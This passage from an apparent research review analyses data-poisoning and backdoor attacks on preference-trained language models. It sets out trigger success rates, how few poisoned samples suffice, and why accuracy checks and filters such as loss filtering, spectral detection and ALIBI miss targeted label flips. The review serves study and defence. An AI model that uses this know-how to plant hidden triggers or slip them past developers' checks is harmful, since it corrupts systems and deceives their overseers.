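In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison of models, using DPO to train 22 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. One of their two attacks was meant to make the model mention a target (Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration) when the prompt contained a certain short sentence, the trigger. They corrupted 3% of HH-RLHF, about 4,800 comparisons, by adding the trigger to the prompt and a mention of the target to the preferred answer. They defined attack success as the percentage of answers that mentioned the target when the trigger was present, minus the same percentage for a clean model.

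Average success ranged from 0.7% to 81.9%. The table shows a selection of the models:

| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9b | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Llama-2-7b | 4.3% | 95.9% | 94.9% | 72.4% | 66.9% |
| Llama-2-13b | 11.1% | 2.1% | 25.2% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3-8b | 5.6% | 86.1% | 14.3% | 64.1% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 3.4% | 47.0% | 22.5% | 0.8% | 18.4% |
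| Qwen-2.5-7b | 3.8% | 1.7% | 77.7% | 40.9% | 31.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14b | 77.4% | 83.7% | 72.1% | 79.9% | 78.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32b | 66.5% | 76.8% | 54.4% | 18.5% | 54.0% |
| Qwen-1.5-14b | 64.8% | 82.9% | 97.5% | 82.3% | 81.9% |

Larger models were not consistently harder to corrupt. The larger Llama-2 was much harder to corrupt than the smaller one, but Qwen-2.5 became more vulnerable between 7 and 14 billion parameters and then somewhat less vulnerable at 32 billion. Success rates for immigration were 64.1% on Llama-3-8b and 0.8% on Llama-3.1-8b, a closely related model of the same size. Chance in a particular training run may explain much of such differences, so these numbers are a poor basis for ranking the models.

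Fu and colleagues suggest that the attack's success may depend on how often clean models mention the target. This doesn't seem to explain the result for Starbucks, which the clean Llama-2-7b mentioned in only 2 of 8,552 answers. With the trigger, the attack raised that to about 95%. A policy trained by PPO would rarely have sampled an answer that mentioned Starbucks, but DPO doesn't depend on sampling.

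The choice of trigger also made a large difference. The main experiment used a short sentence that is common in ordinary conversation. With other triggers, success for Tesla in Llama-3-8b ranged from 5.1% to 96.6%. Phrases that were out of place in the conversation tended to work better, presumably because ordinary text gives the model less evidence about them for the corrupted comparisons to overcome.

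Corrupting the supervised fine-tuning data instead was more effective for all three models tested. Average success rose from 3.6% to 86.4% for Phi-2, the least vulnerable of the three. Fine-tuning directly raises the probability of an answer that mentions the target. DPO only has to separate the preferred answer from the rejected one, and here it could often do that without teaching the model to mention the target, because the edited answer was otherwise close to one that human annotators had already preferred.

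Behaviour without the trigger changed little by the benchmark's own measure. For 21 of the 22 models, the average frequency of the target differed from the clean model's by less than 3 percentage points. The exception was Llama-2-13b, at about 7 points. But a small difference in points can be a large relative change when the clean frequency is close to zero. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, a difference of 0.47 points meant that mentions without the trigger rose ninefold, from about 5 to about 45 in 8,552 answers, although a user would probably never notice.

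The second attack flipped labels on 5% of UltraFeedback to make answers worse on one quality when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, and instruction-following by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points and honesty by at most 12. The outcome therefore varied less between models and more with the quality the attacker chose.

### How little is enough?

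Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a curve to the frequency of the target. For Tesla in Llama-3-8b, the result was

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

Here $f$ is the frequency of Tesla in the answers, $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction, and the logarithm is natural. At $r = 0$ the curve gives a frequency of 0.061%, which matches the clean model's 5 mentions in 8,552 answers.

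| Poisoning rate | Corrupted comparisons | Predicted frequency | Predicted mentions in 8,552 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.061% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 161 | 0.070% | 6 |
| 1% | 1,608 | 0.25% | 22 |
| 2% | 3,216 | 1.1% | 91 |
| 3% | 4,824 | 4.5% | 382 |
| 5% | 8,040 | 79% | 6,717 |

The frequency doubles with every additional 0.48 percentage points of poisoning. It therefore rises about 18-fold between 1% and 3% poisoning, but only about 15% between 0 and 0.1%, which is less than one extra mention in the whole test set.

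In Fu and colleagues' curve for Tesla, a small amount of poisoned data has almost no effect, and most of the effect appears above 3%. This suggests nearly the opposite of their conclusion that "even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially impact" a model's behaviour. The curve also has to stop being exponential soon after 3%, since it would otherwise pass 100% at a poisoning rate of 5.2%.

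The fit for Trump in the same model is worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 compared with 0.97 for Tesla. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the fitted curve predicts an impossible frequency of 189%. The observed frequency was about 86%, so this attack probably levelled off at a lower poisoning rate than the Tesla attack did. Very little poison may well be enough for some targets, but a single exponential curve is a poor way to find them.

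### Attacks through platforms, votes and automatic checkers

Researchers have more recently studied other points where an attacker could influence training. Entezami and Naseh tested their corrupted training platform on 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which contained hate speech. Flipping 25% of the labels in that quarter, or about 6% of the whole dataset, shifted the policies' answers towards lower scores from a clean reward model. A partial shift is about what one would expect, because under the formula for random flips, flipping 25% of the labels in that quarter halves the majority for the better answer there but doesn't reverse it. The policies were versions of GPT-2 with fewer than a billion parameters, and the size and shape of the shift varied between them.

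Attackers may not need access to the training pipeline. Hilel and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a small number of malicious votes from ordinary users was enough to make a model give other users false information.

Some developers now replace the reward model with an automatic checker, such as one that verifies answers to mathematics problems. This removes the human comparisons, but the training data can still be poisoned. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoning less than 2% of the training data planted a trigger without any change to the checker. The trigger lowered performance on safety tests by 73% on average, while performance on ordinary tasks didn't suffer. The poisoned items rewarded harmful answers and penalised refusals, so training pushed the policy towards harmful answers and away from its usual refusals.

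### Number or share?

None of the results so far show whether an attacker must corrupt a certain number of items or a certain share of the data. The difference matters because datasets keep growing, which makes attacks harder only if the attacker needs a certain share.

Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that the share of poisoned data matters, not just the number of poisoned prompts the policy sees. With 3% of the data poisoned, the universal trigger failed after one pass of PPO and worked after two, though less well than after one pass with 5% poisoned. The two passes at 3% exposed the policy to more poisoned prompts (about 2,550, compared with about 2,130), so the number alone can't explain the result.

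This is weak evidence, however, because training on the same prompt twice is not equivalent to training on two different prompts. The two policies also had different reward models. The reward model trained on 3% poisoned data was less corrupted, ranking 38% of triggered pairs correctly compared with 28% for the other.

The strongest evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters, rather than their share of the training data, comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest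 models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. They didn't study comparisons, reward models or reinforcement learning, so their figure of 250 doesn't apply to any of the attacks above. Gibberish is also an unusually simple target.

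The local corruption rate may reconcile much of this. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data always contained as many clean harmful requests as poisoned ones, and the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions. Adding those instructions lowered the poisoned share of the whole dataset, but the local rate, the poisoned share of the harmful requests, stayed at 50%. The added data contained little evidence against the attack, so it unsurprisingly did little to weaken the attack.

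The same reasoning applies to the car maker. If 400 of a dataset's 100,000 comparisons concern the company, an attacker must flip 160 labels that favor fair answers to produce a tie. If the dataset grows to a million comparisons and none of the new ones concern the car maker, 160 flips are still enough, and the share of the dataset the attacker must flip falls from 0.16% to 0.016%. If comparisons about the car maker also grow tenfold, the attacker needs 1,600 flips and the share stays at 0.16%.

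Real models separate topics less cleanly than this, so extra data on other subjects can still weaken an attack somewhat, as it seems to have done for the reward models of Baumgärtner and colleagues. PoisonBench can't separate the effect of the number of corrupted comparisons from the effect of their share, because Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, so both rose together. A proper test for human feedback would hold the number of corrupted comparisons constant and add clean ones, first on unrelated topics and then on the target itself.

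## Why overall accuracy misses a narrow change

In most of the attacks above, the reward model's overall accuracy moved by about a percentage point, while its behaviour on the target changed a lot. This is mostly because overall accuracy is an average over all the examples in the test set, and a narrow change affects only a small share of those examples.

### Dilution

Let topic $k$ hold a share $q_k$ of the test comparisons, and let $a_k$ be the reward model's accuracy on that topic. Overall accuracy is then

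$$A = \sum_k q_k a_k$$

If accuracy changes by $\Delta$ on one topic with share $q$ and stays the same everywhere else, overall accuracy changes by $q\Delta$.

Suppose comparisons about the car maker make up 0.5% of the test set, and a clean reward model orders 73% of them the way the annotators did. If a saboteur reverses the model's preference on all of them, accuracy on the topic falls to 27%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.005 × 46 = 0.23 percentage points, for instance from 73% to 72.77%.

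A test set is a sample, so its score has a sampling error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of an accuracy $A$ measured on $n$ test items as $\sqrt{A(1-A)/n}$. With 2,200 comparisons, about the size of Rando and Tramèr's test sets, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points, four times the fall in accuracy. Drawing a different 2,200 comparisons would usually change the score by more than the attack did.

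To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a developer needs about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{A(1-A)}{(q\Delta)^2}$$

comparisons. That comes to about 290,000, almost twice as many as HH-RLHF has for training. Even this assumes that the developer knows the clean model's accuracy exactly. If they have to estimate it on a separate sample, both samples need about 580,000.

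Since $q$ is squared, the number rises quickly as the topic gets smaller. The table assumes the same reversal, from 73% to 27%.

| Topic's share of the test set | Fall in overall accuracy | Test comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 points | 730 |
| 5% | 2.3 points | 2,900 |
| 1% | 0.46 points | 73,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.23 points | 290,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.046 points | 7.3 million |

Ordinary benchmarks have far too few questions to detect the differences in the bottom rows. Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, which in a worked example is enough to detect a three-point difference between two models. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 0.23-point difference would take about 165,000 questions.

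Testing the topic alone takes about ten comparisons. Suppose the developer flags the reward model if it gets four or fewer of the ten right. A clean model with 73% accuracy would be flagged only 3% of the time, and the reversed model would be flagged 90% of the time.

The two tests differ so much because only about 1,460 of the 290,000 comparisons concern the car maker, and the rest add noise. Even the set of 2,200 should contain about eleven comparisons on the topic, enough to reveal the reversal if someone scored them separately. But the developer has to know which topic to score, and checking many topics creates other problems.

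A reversal is harder to detect on a topic where honest annotators disagree. If they split 60 to 40, a model that always sides with the majority scores 60%, and a fully reversed one scores 40%. Accuracy on the topic falls by 20 points instead of 46, and a test using only that topic needs about 50 comparisons to detect the drop. Contested topics also need the fewest flipped labels to reverse.

### Scoring two models on the same comparisons

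A developer can compare two reward models more precisely by running both on the same test set, because some comparisons are hard for both models and this shared difficulty cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Miller calls this a "free" reduction in variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends using the same test set in general, and notes that the variance of the difference can fall to zero if the two models' results are perfectly correlated.

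For reward models, what matters is how often exactly one of the two gets a comparison right. Call this share $c$. The variance of the difference on a single comparison is approximately $c$, so the number of comparisons needed is about

$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{c}{(q\Delta)^2}$$

In the best case, the clean and corrupted models differ only on the car maker. Then $c$ is 0.5% and about 7,400 comparisons are enough, which is a realistic size for a test set.

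However, two reward models trained separately also differ on other topics. Churn is the share of items on which two models disagree. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) shows that churn can be as high as the sum of the two models' error rates and as low as zero, so it can't be calculated from accuracy alone. Two reward models that are each 73% accurate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 54% of items. If they disagreed on 10% of the comparisons outside the topic, detecting the fall would take about 155,000 comparisons.

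The developer also can't learn from a larger test set why two models differ. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, that affect the finished model's accuracy. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model three times with the same recipe but different random seeds. On 22,561 test pairs, the accuracies were 74.32%, 74.88% and 74.55%. The highest and lowest are 0.56 points apart, more than twice the fall in the example, even though nobody had corrupted anything.

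The standard deviation across the three runs is about 0.28 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. With that much variation, one clean model would score at least 0.23 points below another more than a quarter of the time. To separate the attack from this variation, a developer would need to train about 24 reward models on the suspect data and 24 on clean data, then compare the averages. Some of the variation comes from the particular test pairs and would shrink on a larger test set, so fewer models may be enough. The variation can be larger on smaller benchmarks. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that scores on RewardBench 2 varied by about 1.1 points across five seeds, and by 7.2 points in one category.

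The comparison also requires a model trained on clean data, but a developer who had a dataset known to be clean would train on it. In practice they would probably compare the new reward model with the previous version. That version was trained on different data, which is another reason the scores might differ.

### A trigger that never appears in the test set

A trigger can make the dilution complete. If the corrupted behaviour appears only when a prompt contains a made-up word, and no test prompt contains that word, then $q$ is zero. Overall accuracy doesn't change, apart from side effects and chance, so no number of comparisons is enough to detect the attack, even with pairing and retraining.

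Rando and Tramèr could measure their trigger's effect only because they knew the trigger word, which a developer would not know. They conclude that such attacks are "hard to detect using conventional evaluation" because the poisoned models have normal accuracy on unmodified prompts.

More ordinary triggers may appear in a test set by chance. A phrase that occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts has about a 20% chance of appearing at least once among 2,200. But the reward model already gets more than a quarter of comparisons wrong, so a single error on a prompt containing the trigger would not stand out.

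### When the test labels are corrupt too

So far the test labels have been uncorrupted. But developers often collect one pool of comparisons and set aside a random part of it for testing. If the pool is corrupted, the test set contains about the same share of false labels as the training set, and a reward model that has learned the corruption is marked correct when it reproduces those labels.

In the earlier case, 400 comparisons concern the car maker, honest annotators choose the fair answer 90% of the time, and the saboteur flips 250 of the labels that favour the fair answer. After the flips, only 27.5% of the labels on this topic favour the fair answer. The table shows how a clean model that always prefers the fair answer and a corrupted model that always prefers the hostile one would score on this topic.

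| Reward model | Accuracy on honest labels | Accuracy on labels from the corrupted pool |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the fair answer | 90% | 27.5% |
| Prefers the hostile answer | 10% | 72.5% |

On the corrupted labels, the corrupted model scores 45 points higher. The topic is 0.4% of the data, so this adds 0.18 points to its overall accuracy, too little to notice. A developer who does notice will draw the wrong conclusion, because a filter that removes the false labels will slightly lower accuracy on the held-out data and so look harmful. Tuning any other setting on held-out data has the same problem.

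Scoring the topic separately doesn't help here. The corrupted model scores 72.5%, almost exactly what one would expect from a healthy reward model, while the clean model's 27.5% looks very poor. Ten comparisons were enough to expose the reversal earlier only because their labels were uncorrupted.

The effect can be larger with triggers. Rando and Tramèr kept their test labels clean, but suppose they had instead held out a random part of the poisoned data, so that 10% of the test comparisons contained the trigger and had swapped labels. Given the accuracies they measured, the poisoned 7B model would have scored about 74% on this test set and the clean model about 68.5%, so a developer choosing between them by overall accuracy would have picked the poisoned one.

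A random split of comparisons puts each annotator's labels in both the training and test sets, so a malicious annotator can corrupt both. The problem is worse when few people do the labelling. In the safety dataset with 70 annotators, Wu and colleagues calculate that four malicious ones could poison nearly 6% of the data, and a random split would give them nearly 6% of the test labels as well. Having different people label the test set avoids most of this problem.

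Labels from separate annotators are harder to interpret because even honest annotators have different tastes. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were 2.8 points less accurate on annotators whose labels they had not been trained on. That gap is twelve times the fall in the car maker example, so a developer who saw it would reasonably attribute it to taste. The separate labels are still useful because they let a developer find a reversal by checking the right topic.

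### Ordinary disagreement as cover

A drop in a reward model's accuracy is hard to interpret because the expected accuracy depends on how often annotators agree, which varies between projects. A reward model trained on a new dataset might have 68% accuracy because of false labels, harder questions, or more varied annotators.

Wu and colleagues rely on this when they define an attack as stealthy if accuracy on the test set "does not significantly degrade". They did not design any of their methods to preserve accuracy and checked it only after the attack, yet the effect on it was limited, particularly when they flipped between 1% and 5% of the labels. They also argue that a drop of more than 10% need not make the data look less credible, because people would attribute it to disagreement. A high enough error rate would still reveal the attack.

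Whether a developer would notice a drop of that size seems to depend on what they can compare it with. If the dataset is new and has no history, the drop could plausibly go unnoticed. But a team that retrains its reward model every month and sees accuracy fall from 73% to 63% would surely investigate, even if it first suspected a bug.

Reversing the preferences on one topic lowers accuracy on that topic by 46 points, so overall accuracy falls by ten points only if the topic makes up about 22% of the test set. An attack on a single company will affect a far smaller share, so the drop in overall accuracy will be much less than ten points.

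For the same reason, unchanged accuracy is a weak test of stealth. Any attack that affects only 0.5% of the test set passes, however clumsy it is. The test shows that the attack had little effect outside its target, but not that it would go undetected if someone read the labels, compared annotators or asked the model about the target.

### The same flat score, two different models

Shen and colleagues found that accuracy also falls slowly as random label noise increases, which makes a flat score easy to misread. A few hundred false labels among 100,000 can't matter if they are scattered at random, but they could if somebody has chosen them.

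Two reward models that each lose 0.23 points of accuracy on 100,000 honest comparisons both make 230 more mistakes than before. If random noise caused the loss and affected all topics equally, about one of the extra mistakes concerns the car maker, and accuracy on that topic is still close to 73%. If targeted corruption caused it, all 230 concern the car maker, and the model now gives hostile answers higher scores.

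| Cause of the loss | Overall accuracy | Extra mistakes about the car maker | Accuracy on the car maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 72.77% | about 1 | 72.8% |
| Targeted corruption | 72.77% | 230 | 27% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish these two models because it counts mistakes without recording where they occur. A flat score is fairly good evidence that the ordering has survived random noise, but if the corruption is targeted, the score is evidence only about the other 99.5% of the comparisons. The developer usually doesn't know which kind of corruption they are dealing with.

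Even without an attack, reward models with the same accuracy can rank answers differently. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) retrained reward models 25 times and found that they performed similarly on data like their training data but diverged on unfamiliar data. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same labels gave substantially different scores to the same answers. These models shared a frozen language model and differed only in the final layer that produces the score, so training ten complete models might well produce larger differences.

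### What accuracy says about the finished policy

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy because they expect it to predict how good the policy will be. Recent work suggests that accuracy is a rather poor predictor, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

Overall accuracy can miss a narrow change partly because it ignores the size of the reward gap between answers, which affects how fast the policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves that training is slow when reward variance is low, meaning that the reward model's scores differ little across the policy's own answers to a prompt, however accurate the model is.

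The experiments used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained Pythia-2.8B on several imperfect substitutes. The researchers also built a perfectly accurate substitute by moving the true scores closer together without changing their order. It improved the policy much more slowly than substitutes that got about a third of the policy's own answer pairs in the wrong order. After one pass over the prompts, improvement in true reward had a correlation of −0.51 with a reward model's accuracy on the standard dataset and 0.83 with its reward variance. The negative correlation is partly due to the design, because the perfectly accurate model was built to train the policy poorly. The paper notes that the relationship depends on which reward models are included.

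In a broader test, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. The correlation between accuracy and policy improvement was again weak, staying below 0.4 and turning negative in some settings. It stayed below 0.4 even for improved versions of accuracy that ignore mistakes that shouldn't affect training. One version ignores a wrong ranking if the rejected answers all score below the policy's average for that prompt, because training would not push the policy towards them.

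Such refinements probably wouldn't help against a narrow attack. If hostile answers about the car maker now score above the policy's average, as one would expect, the improved score would still count the reversed preference as a mistake. But the score is an average over all prompts, so the mistake is diluted as before. Shang and colleagues also tried weighting each comparison by how likely the policy is to write the answers. This weighting would dilute the mistake further if the policy rarely writes hostile answers.

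Reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict show a similar pattern. *R-Align* (2026) reports that their accuracies on one benchmark all fell between 73% and 76%, and correlated only weakly ($r = 0.366$) with the performance of the resulting policies. A stricter score that also takes the reasoning into account correlated much more strongly ($r = 0.947$). Correlations tend to be weak when one of the variables hardly varies, so the 0.366 may partly reflect the narrow range of accuracies. A developer would face the same narrow range when the candidate models are nearly equal in accuracy, and accuracy would not help them choose.

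Accuracy is a better predictor of results when the developer uses the reward model to pick the best of several answers than when the developer trains a policy with it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers per prompt, and the correlation between their RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They also trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. A low score was a rough warning sign, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 all led to similarly good policies, as long as they were built from the same line of language models as the policy and trained on similar kinds of prompts. When either condition wasn't met, policies did much worse, even if the reward model's score was high. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good accuracy score is necessary but not sufficient for successful RLHF.

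High accuracy shows that the reward model has learned to order most answers the way the test labels do, which would not happen if the training run were broken or the dataset were mostly random. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, more accurate reward models are also usually less prone to reward hacking, where the policy finds answers that score well without being good. A perfectly accurate reward model is provably optimal for picking the best of several answers.

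High overall accuracy also limits how large a reversed topic can be, but only loosely. Suppose the reward model would score 77% on every topic without interference, which is about the highest agreement rate among the projects above. An overall accuracy of 73% is then consistent with a complete reversal on topics that make up about 7% of the test set. If comparisons about one company are 0.5% of the data, the preferences about 14 companies could all be reversed.

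Even the correlation of 0.87 offers little protection, because it concerns average performance over a range of tasks. Baumgärtner and colleagues' policies learned to mention Coca Cola through this kind of selection, from reward models with almost the same overall accuracy as clean ones.

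## How defences built for noise perform against targeted corruption

Since overall accuracy can miss a narrow change, a developer might try to remove false labels before training, or train in a way that limits their effect. Most methods for doing this come from work on random errors or on image classifiers. They rely on false labels being a minority among similar examples, or on corrupted examples looking different from the rest. Targeted corruption can violate both assumptions, and most of these methods have performed badly against it in experiments. The evidence is fairly limited because most studies of poisoned preference data demonstrate attacks rather than ways to detect them, as Shi and colleagues note.

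Filtering seems to help with ordinary noise. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) reports that a policy did better when its reward model was trained on only the more robust pairs in HH-RLHF instead of the full dataset.

### Removing the comparisons with the highest loss

In the simplest filter, the developer trains a reward model on all the data, removes the comparisons with the highest loss, and trains a new model on the rest. This works if the first model has learned the honest ordering, because false labels then contradict its scores.

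In the car maker example, 250 flips turn an honest split of 360 to 40 in favour of the fair answer into one of 110 to 290. A model that fits this split gives the fair answer a probability of 27.5%, so the loss is 1.29 on a label for the fair answer and 0.32 on a label for the hostile one. All 110 of the high-loss labels are honest, and removing them would leave no labels that contradict the saboteur's.

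In practice, the filter might not remove any comparisons about the car maker. If honest annotators also split 90 to 10 on everything else, about 10,000 honest labels on other topics favour the less popular answer, each with a loss of 2.30. The version that Wu and colleagues tested removes 1.5 times as many comparisons as the attacker flipped, which is 375 here, and all of them would come from those 10,000. A filter that removed more than 10,000 comparisons would remove some about the car maker, but the first of these would be the 110 honest labels.

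The filter does better against a weaker attack. If the saboteur flips only 100 labels, 260 still favour the fair answer. The 140 labels that favour hostile answers now have the higher loss, and 100 of them are false. But this attack wouldn't have reversed the model's preference even without the filter.

### Spectral outlier detection

A second method uses a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that the model computes for each input, to find corrupted examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) finds the direction in which these representations vary most and scores each example by how far it lies from the average in that direction. It then removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

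The method assumes that a trigger gives the poisoned examples something in common. According to *SCRUB-FL* (2026), their representations become more alike as the model learns to associate the trigger with the attacker's target label. The method works reliably if some threshold separates nearly all clean examples from nearly all poisoned ones.

Poisoned examples are harder to detect this way when the poisoning rate is small. Suppose a share $e$ of the examples is poisoned and the shared feature moves their representations by a distance $\Delta$. This adds about $e(1-e)\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To become the main direction of variation, the shift has to exceed about 4.6 ordinary standard deviations at a poisoning rate of 5%, and about 20 at a rate of 0.25%. The original method reduces this problem by treating each class of image separately, since the poisoned share is higher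 within the attacker's target class, but comparisons don't come in such classes.

A developer could sort the comparisons by topic, but the method's formal condition covers only groups in which less than half of the comparisons are poisoned. If 250 of the 400 comparisons about the car maker are false, the honest minority may lie further from the average and look like the outliers. A false label without a trigger also adds nothing unusual to the text for the method to detect.

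### Meta-Sift and ALIBI

*How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset* (2022) introduced Meta-Sift, which looks for clean examples instead of corrupted ones. It relies on the observation that a model trained only on clean data has a high loss on poisoned examples. It can confidently pick out about 5% of a dataset as clean, and other defences can then use that subset as a trusted reference.

The observation holds for the car maker, since a model trained on honest comparisons would have a high loss on the flipped ones. But honest comparisons about the car maker are hard to find when flipped ones outnumber them. A representative clean subset of 5,000 comparisons would contain only about 20 on the car maker, and an unrepresentative one could easily contain none.

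ALIBI, a method from privacy research, adds random noise to the labels, then uses the model's own predictions to estimate the original labels. *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (2021) developed it to meet label differential privacy, under which changing one label can change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. When $\varepsilon$ is low, one false label can't do much damage.

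The guarantee weakens quickly as the number of coordinated false labels grows, because for $k$ labels the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. Keeping it below 2 for 250 flips would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0028. The simplest private method, which flips each label at random, would then have to flip 49.93% of the labels, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Random noise also doesn't undo a reversal. If 27.5% of the labels favour the fair answer, flipping 30% of all labels at random raises that share to only 41%. ALIBI could still help in practice, because its estimates draw on what the model has learned from other comparisons.

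### Tests on falsified preferences

Wu and colleagues tested these four methods against their own attacks. In the language setting, where the attacker flipped 0.3% of the labels, no defence they tried had a significant effect, and the attack still succeeded nearly 100% of the time. ALIBI was entirely ineffective. They did not test Meta-Sift in this setting because it requires repeated training, which was impractical for a model of that size.

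The near-copies in this dataset probably explain much of the failure, since they may have made false labels the majority among similar comparisons. The loss filter would have removed only about 135 of some 30,000 comparisons, and ordinary disagreement presumably produced far more high-loss labels. Wu and colleagues set the number of removals using the true number of flips, an advantage a real developer wouldn't have.

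ALIBI did better on Amazon product reviews. With 10% of the labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promotion and about 40% for demotion. But a promoted product that had started at the bottom of the ranking still outscored about 60% of the others. The loss filter and the spectral method had little effect on this dataset.

In simulated robot control, ALIBI helped considerably on Hopper and Walker but not on Reacher. The spectral method and the loss filter had no significant effect in most cases. With 10% of the labels flipped, the attacks on the robot tasks remained fairly successful against every defence. In the Atari games, ALIBI was again the most effective, the loss filter was usually comparable, and the spectral method was generally ineffective.

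The language result is weak evidence against spectral detection in general because, for text, Wu and colleagues used embeddings of the input rather than the reward model's internal representations. These embeddings can't reflect anything the reward model learned from the false labels.

### Tests on data with a trigger

Spectral detection should be most likely to work when the poisoned comparisons share a trigger. Pathmanathan and colleagues tested this case on their DPO models with 5% of the comparisons poisoned. The poisoned comparisons didn't separate from the clean ones in the models' representations, even though the models had clearly learned the trigger.

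Pathmanathan and colleagues explain that the last layers of an image classifier amplify a trigger because it strongly predicts the wrong class. A language model may be less likely to do this, since a trigger is only one of many things in a prompt that affect the answer.

They also grouped the comparisons by their gradients, on the theory that poisoned examples push the model in an unusual direction. They tried 5 and 10 groups after two, three and four passes over the data. The only groups made up mostly of poisoned comparisons contained one to five items. The dataset had more than 2,000 poisoned comparisons, so removing those groups would have made almost no difference.

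Removing the 10% of comparisons with the highest loss also missed most of the poisoned comparisons. Removing low-loss comparisons caught about 60% of one kind of poisoned comparison but few of the others. A model that has learned the trigger well fits the false labels easily, which would explain why some of them have a low loss. But the developer would have to know which kind of attack to expect before deciding whether to remove high-loss or low-loss comparisons.

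Fu and colleagues report a more successful filter in an appendix to PoisonBench. They used a tool called Superfilter to keep only the 10% of UltraFeedback comparisons with the best instruction-following scores. In the attack that makes answers worse when a trigger appears, the loss of helpfulness fell from 47.96 to 8.44 points for Llama-3-8b and from 50.20 to 6.38 for Qwen-1.5-14b. The effects on instruction-following, truthfulness and honesty also shrank for both models.

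This filter discards about 56,000 of 62,000 comparisons, and the experiment has no control that keeps a random tenth of the data, so some of the benefit may come from training on far fewer poisoned comparisons. The filter also suits this attack, which rewards answers that are poor in some respect. A hostile answer about the car maker can be well written and follow the instructions perfectly, and a quality filter would probably keep it.

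Screening the finished model's answers with Llama Guard, a model that detects unsafe text, hardly helped, presumably because unhelpful answers aren't usually unsafe. Llama-3-8b's helpfulness still fell by 47.51 points.

Removing a backdoor is much easier once the developer has found it. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a poisoned Llama-3-8b on normal answers to prompts containing the trigger, and the number of answers mentioning Tesla fell from 485 to 4, about the same as for a clean model. Training the model away from the poisoned answers reduced the number to zero. However, a developer who suspects an attack may not have the trigger needed for the first method or the poisoned comparisons needed for the second.

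### Noise-tolerant losses

A developer could also keep all the data and change the loss, as rDPO does. rDPO widens the score gaps between responses to undo the effect of uniform flips, so on a topic where most labels are false, it widens the gap in the wrong direction.

For the car maker, plain training on the corrupted labels gives a score gap of −0.97. Correcting for a flip rate of 16%, the rate implied by 73% agreement between annotators, widens the gap to −1.59. If the developer assumes a rate of 30%, the target probability for the fair answer falls below zero, so the gap keeps widening in the saboteur's favour as training continues. Correcting for the true poisoning rate of 0.25% leaves the gap almost unchanged from −0.97.

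Fu and colleagues compared five losses by training Llama-2-7b on HH-RLHF and measuring how far an attack with a trigger lowered the quality of its answers:

| Loss | Attack on helpfulness | Attack on harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37.20 | 22.72 | 29.96 |
| rDPO | 37.74 | 19.43 | 28.59 |
| SLiC-HF | 37.31 | 19.55 | 28.43 |
| SimPO | 32.92 | 22.19 | 27.56 |
| IPO | 29.53 | 15.85 | 22.69 |

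rDPO seems to have made little difference. Fu and colleagues write that it "shows greater vulnerability" despite its design, but on average it was slightly less vulnerable than DPO. It was more vulnerable only on helpfulness, by about half a point, which could easily be chance.

IPO had the lowest average. It replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one that pulls the score gap towards a fixed value, so the gap can't grow without limit. Fu and colleagues suggest that IPO resists the attack partly because it overfits less. But IPO still follows the majority of the labels. If a share $s$ of the labels favours an answer, the best gap under this loss is proportional to $2s-1$, which is negative when $s$ is below one half.

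IPO's advantage also came with a larger change in behaviour when the trigger was absent. The IPO policy's helpfulness then differed from a clean model's by about 21 points, compared with 12 for DPO.

### Tolerating a fixed number of flips

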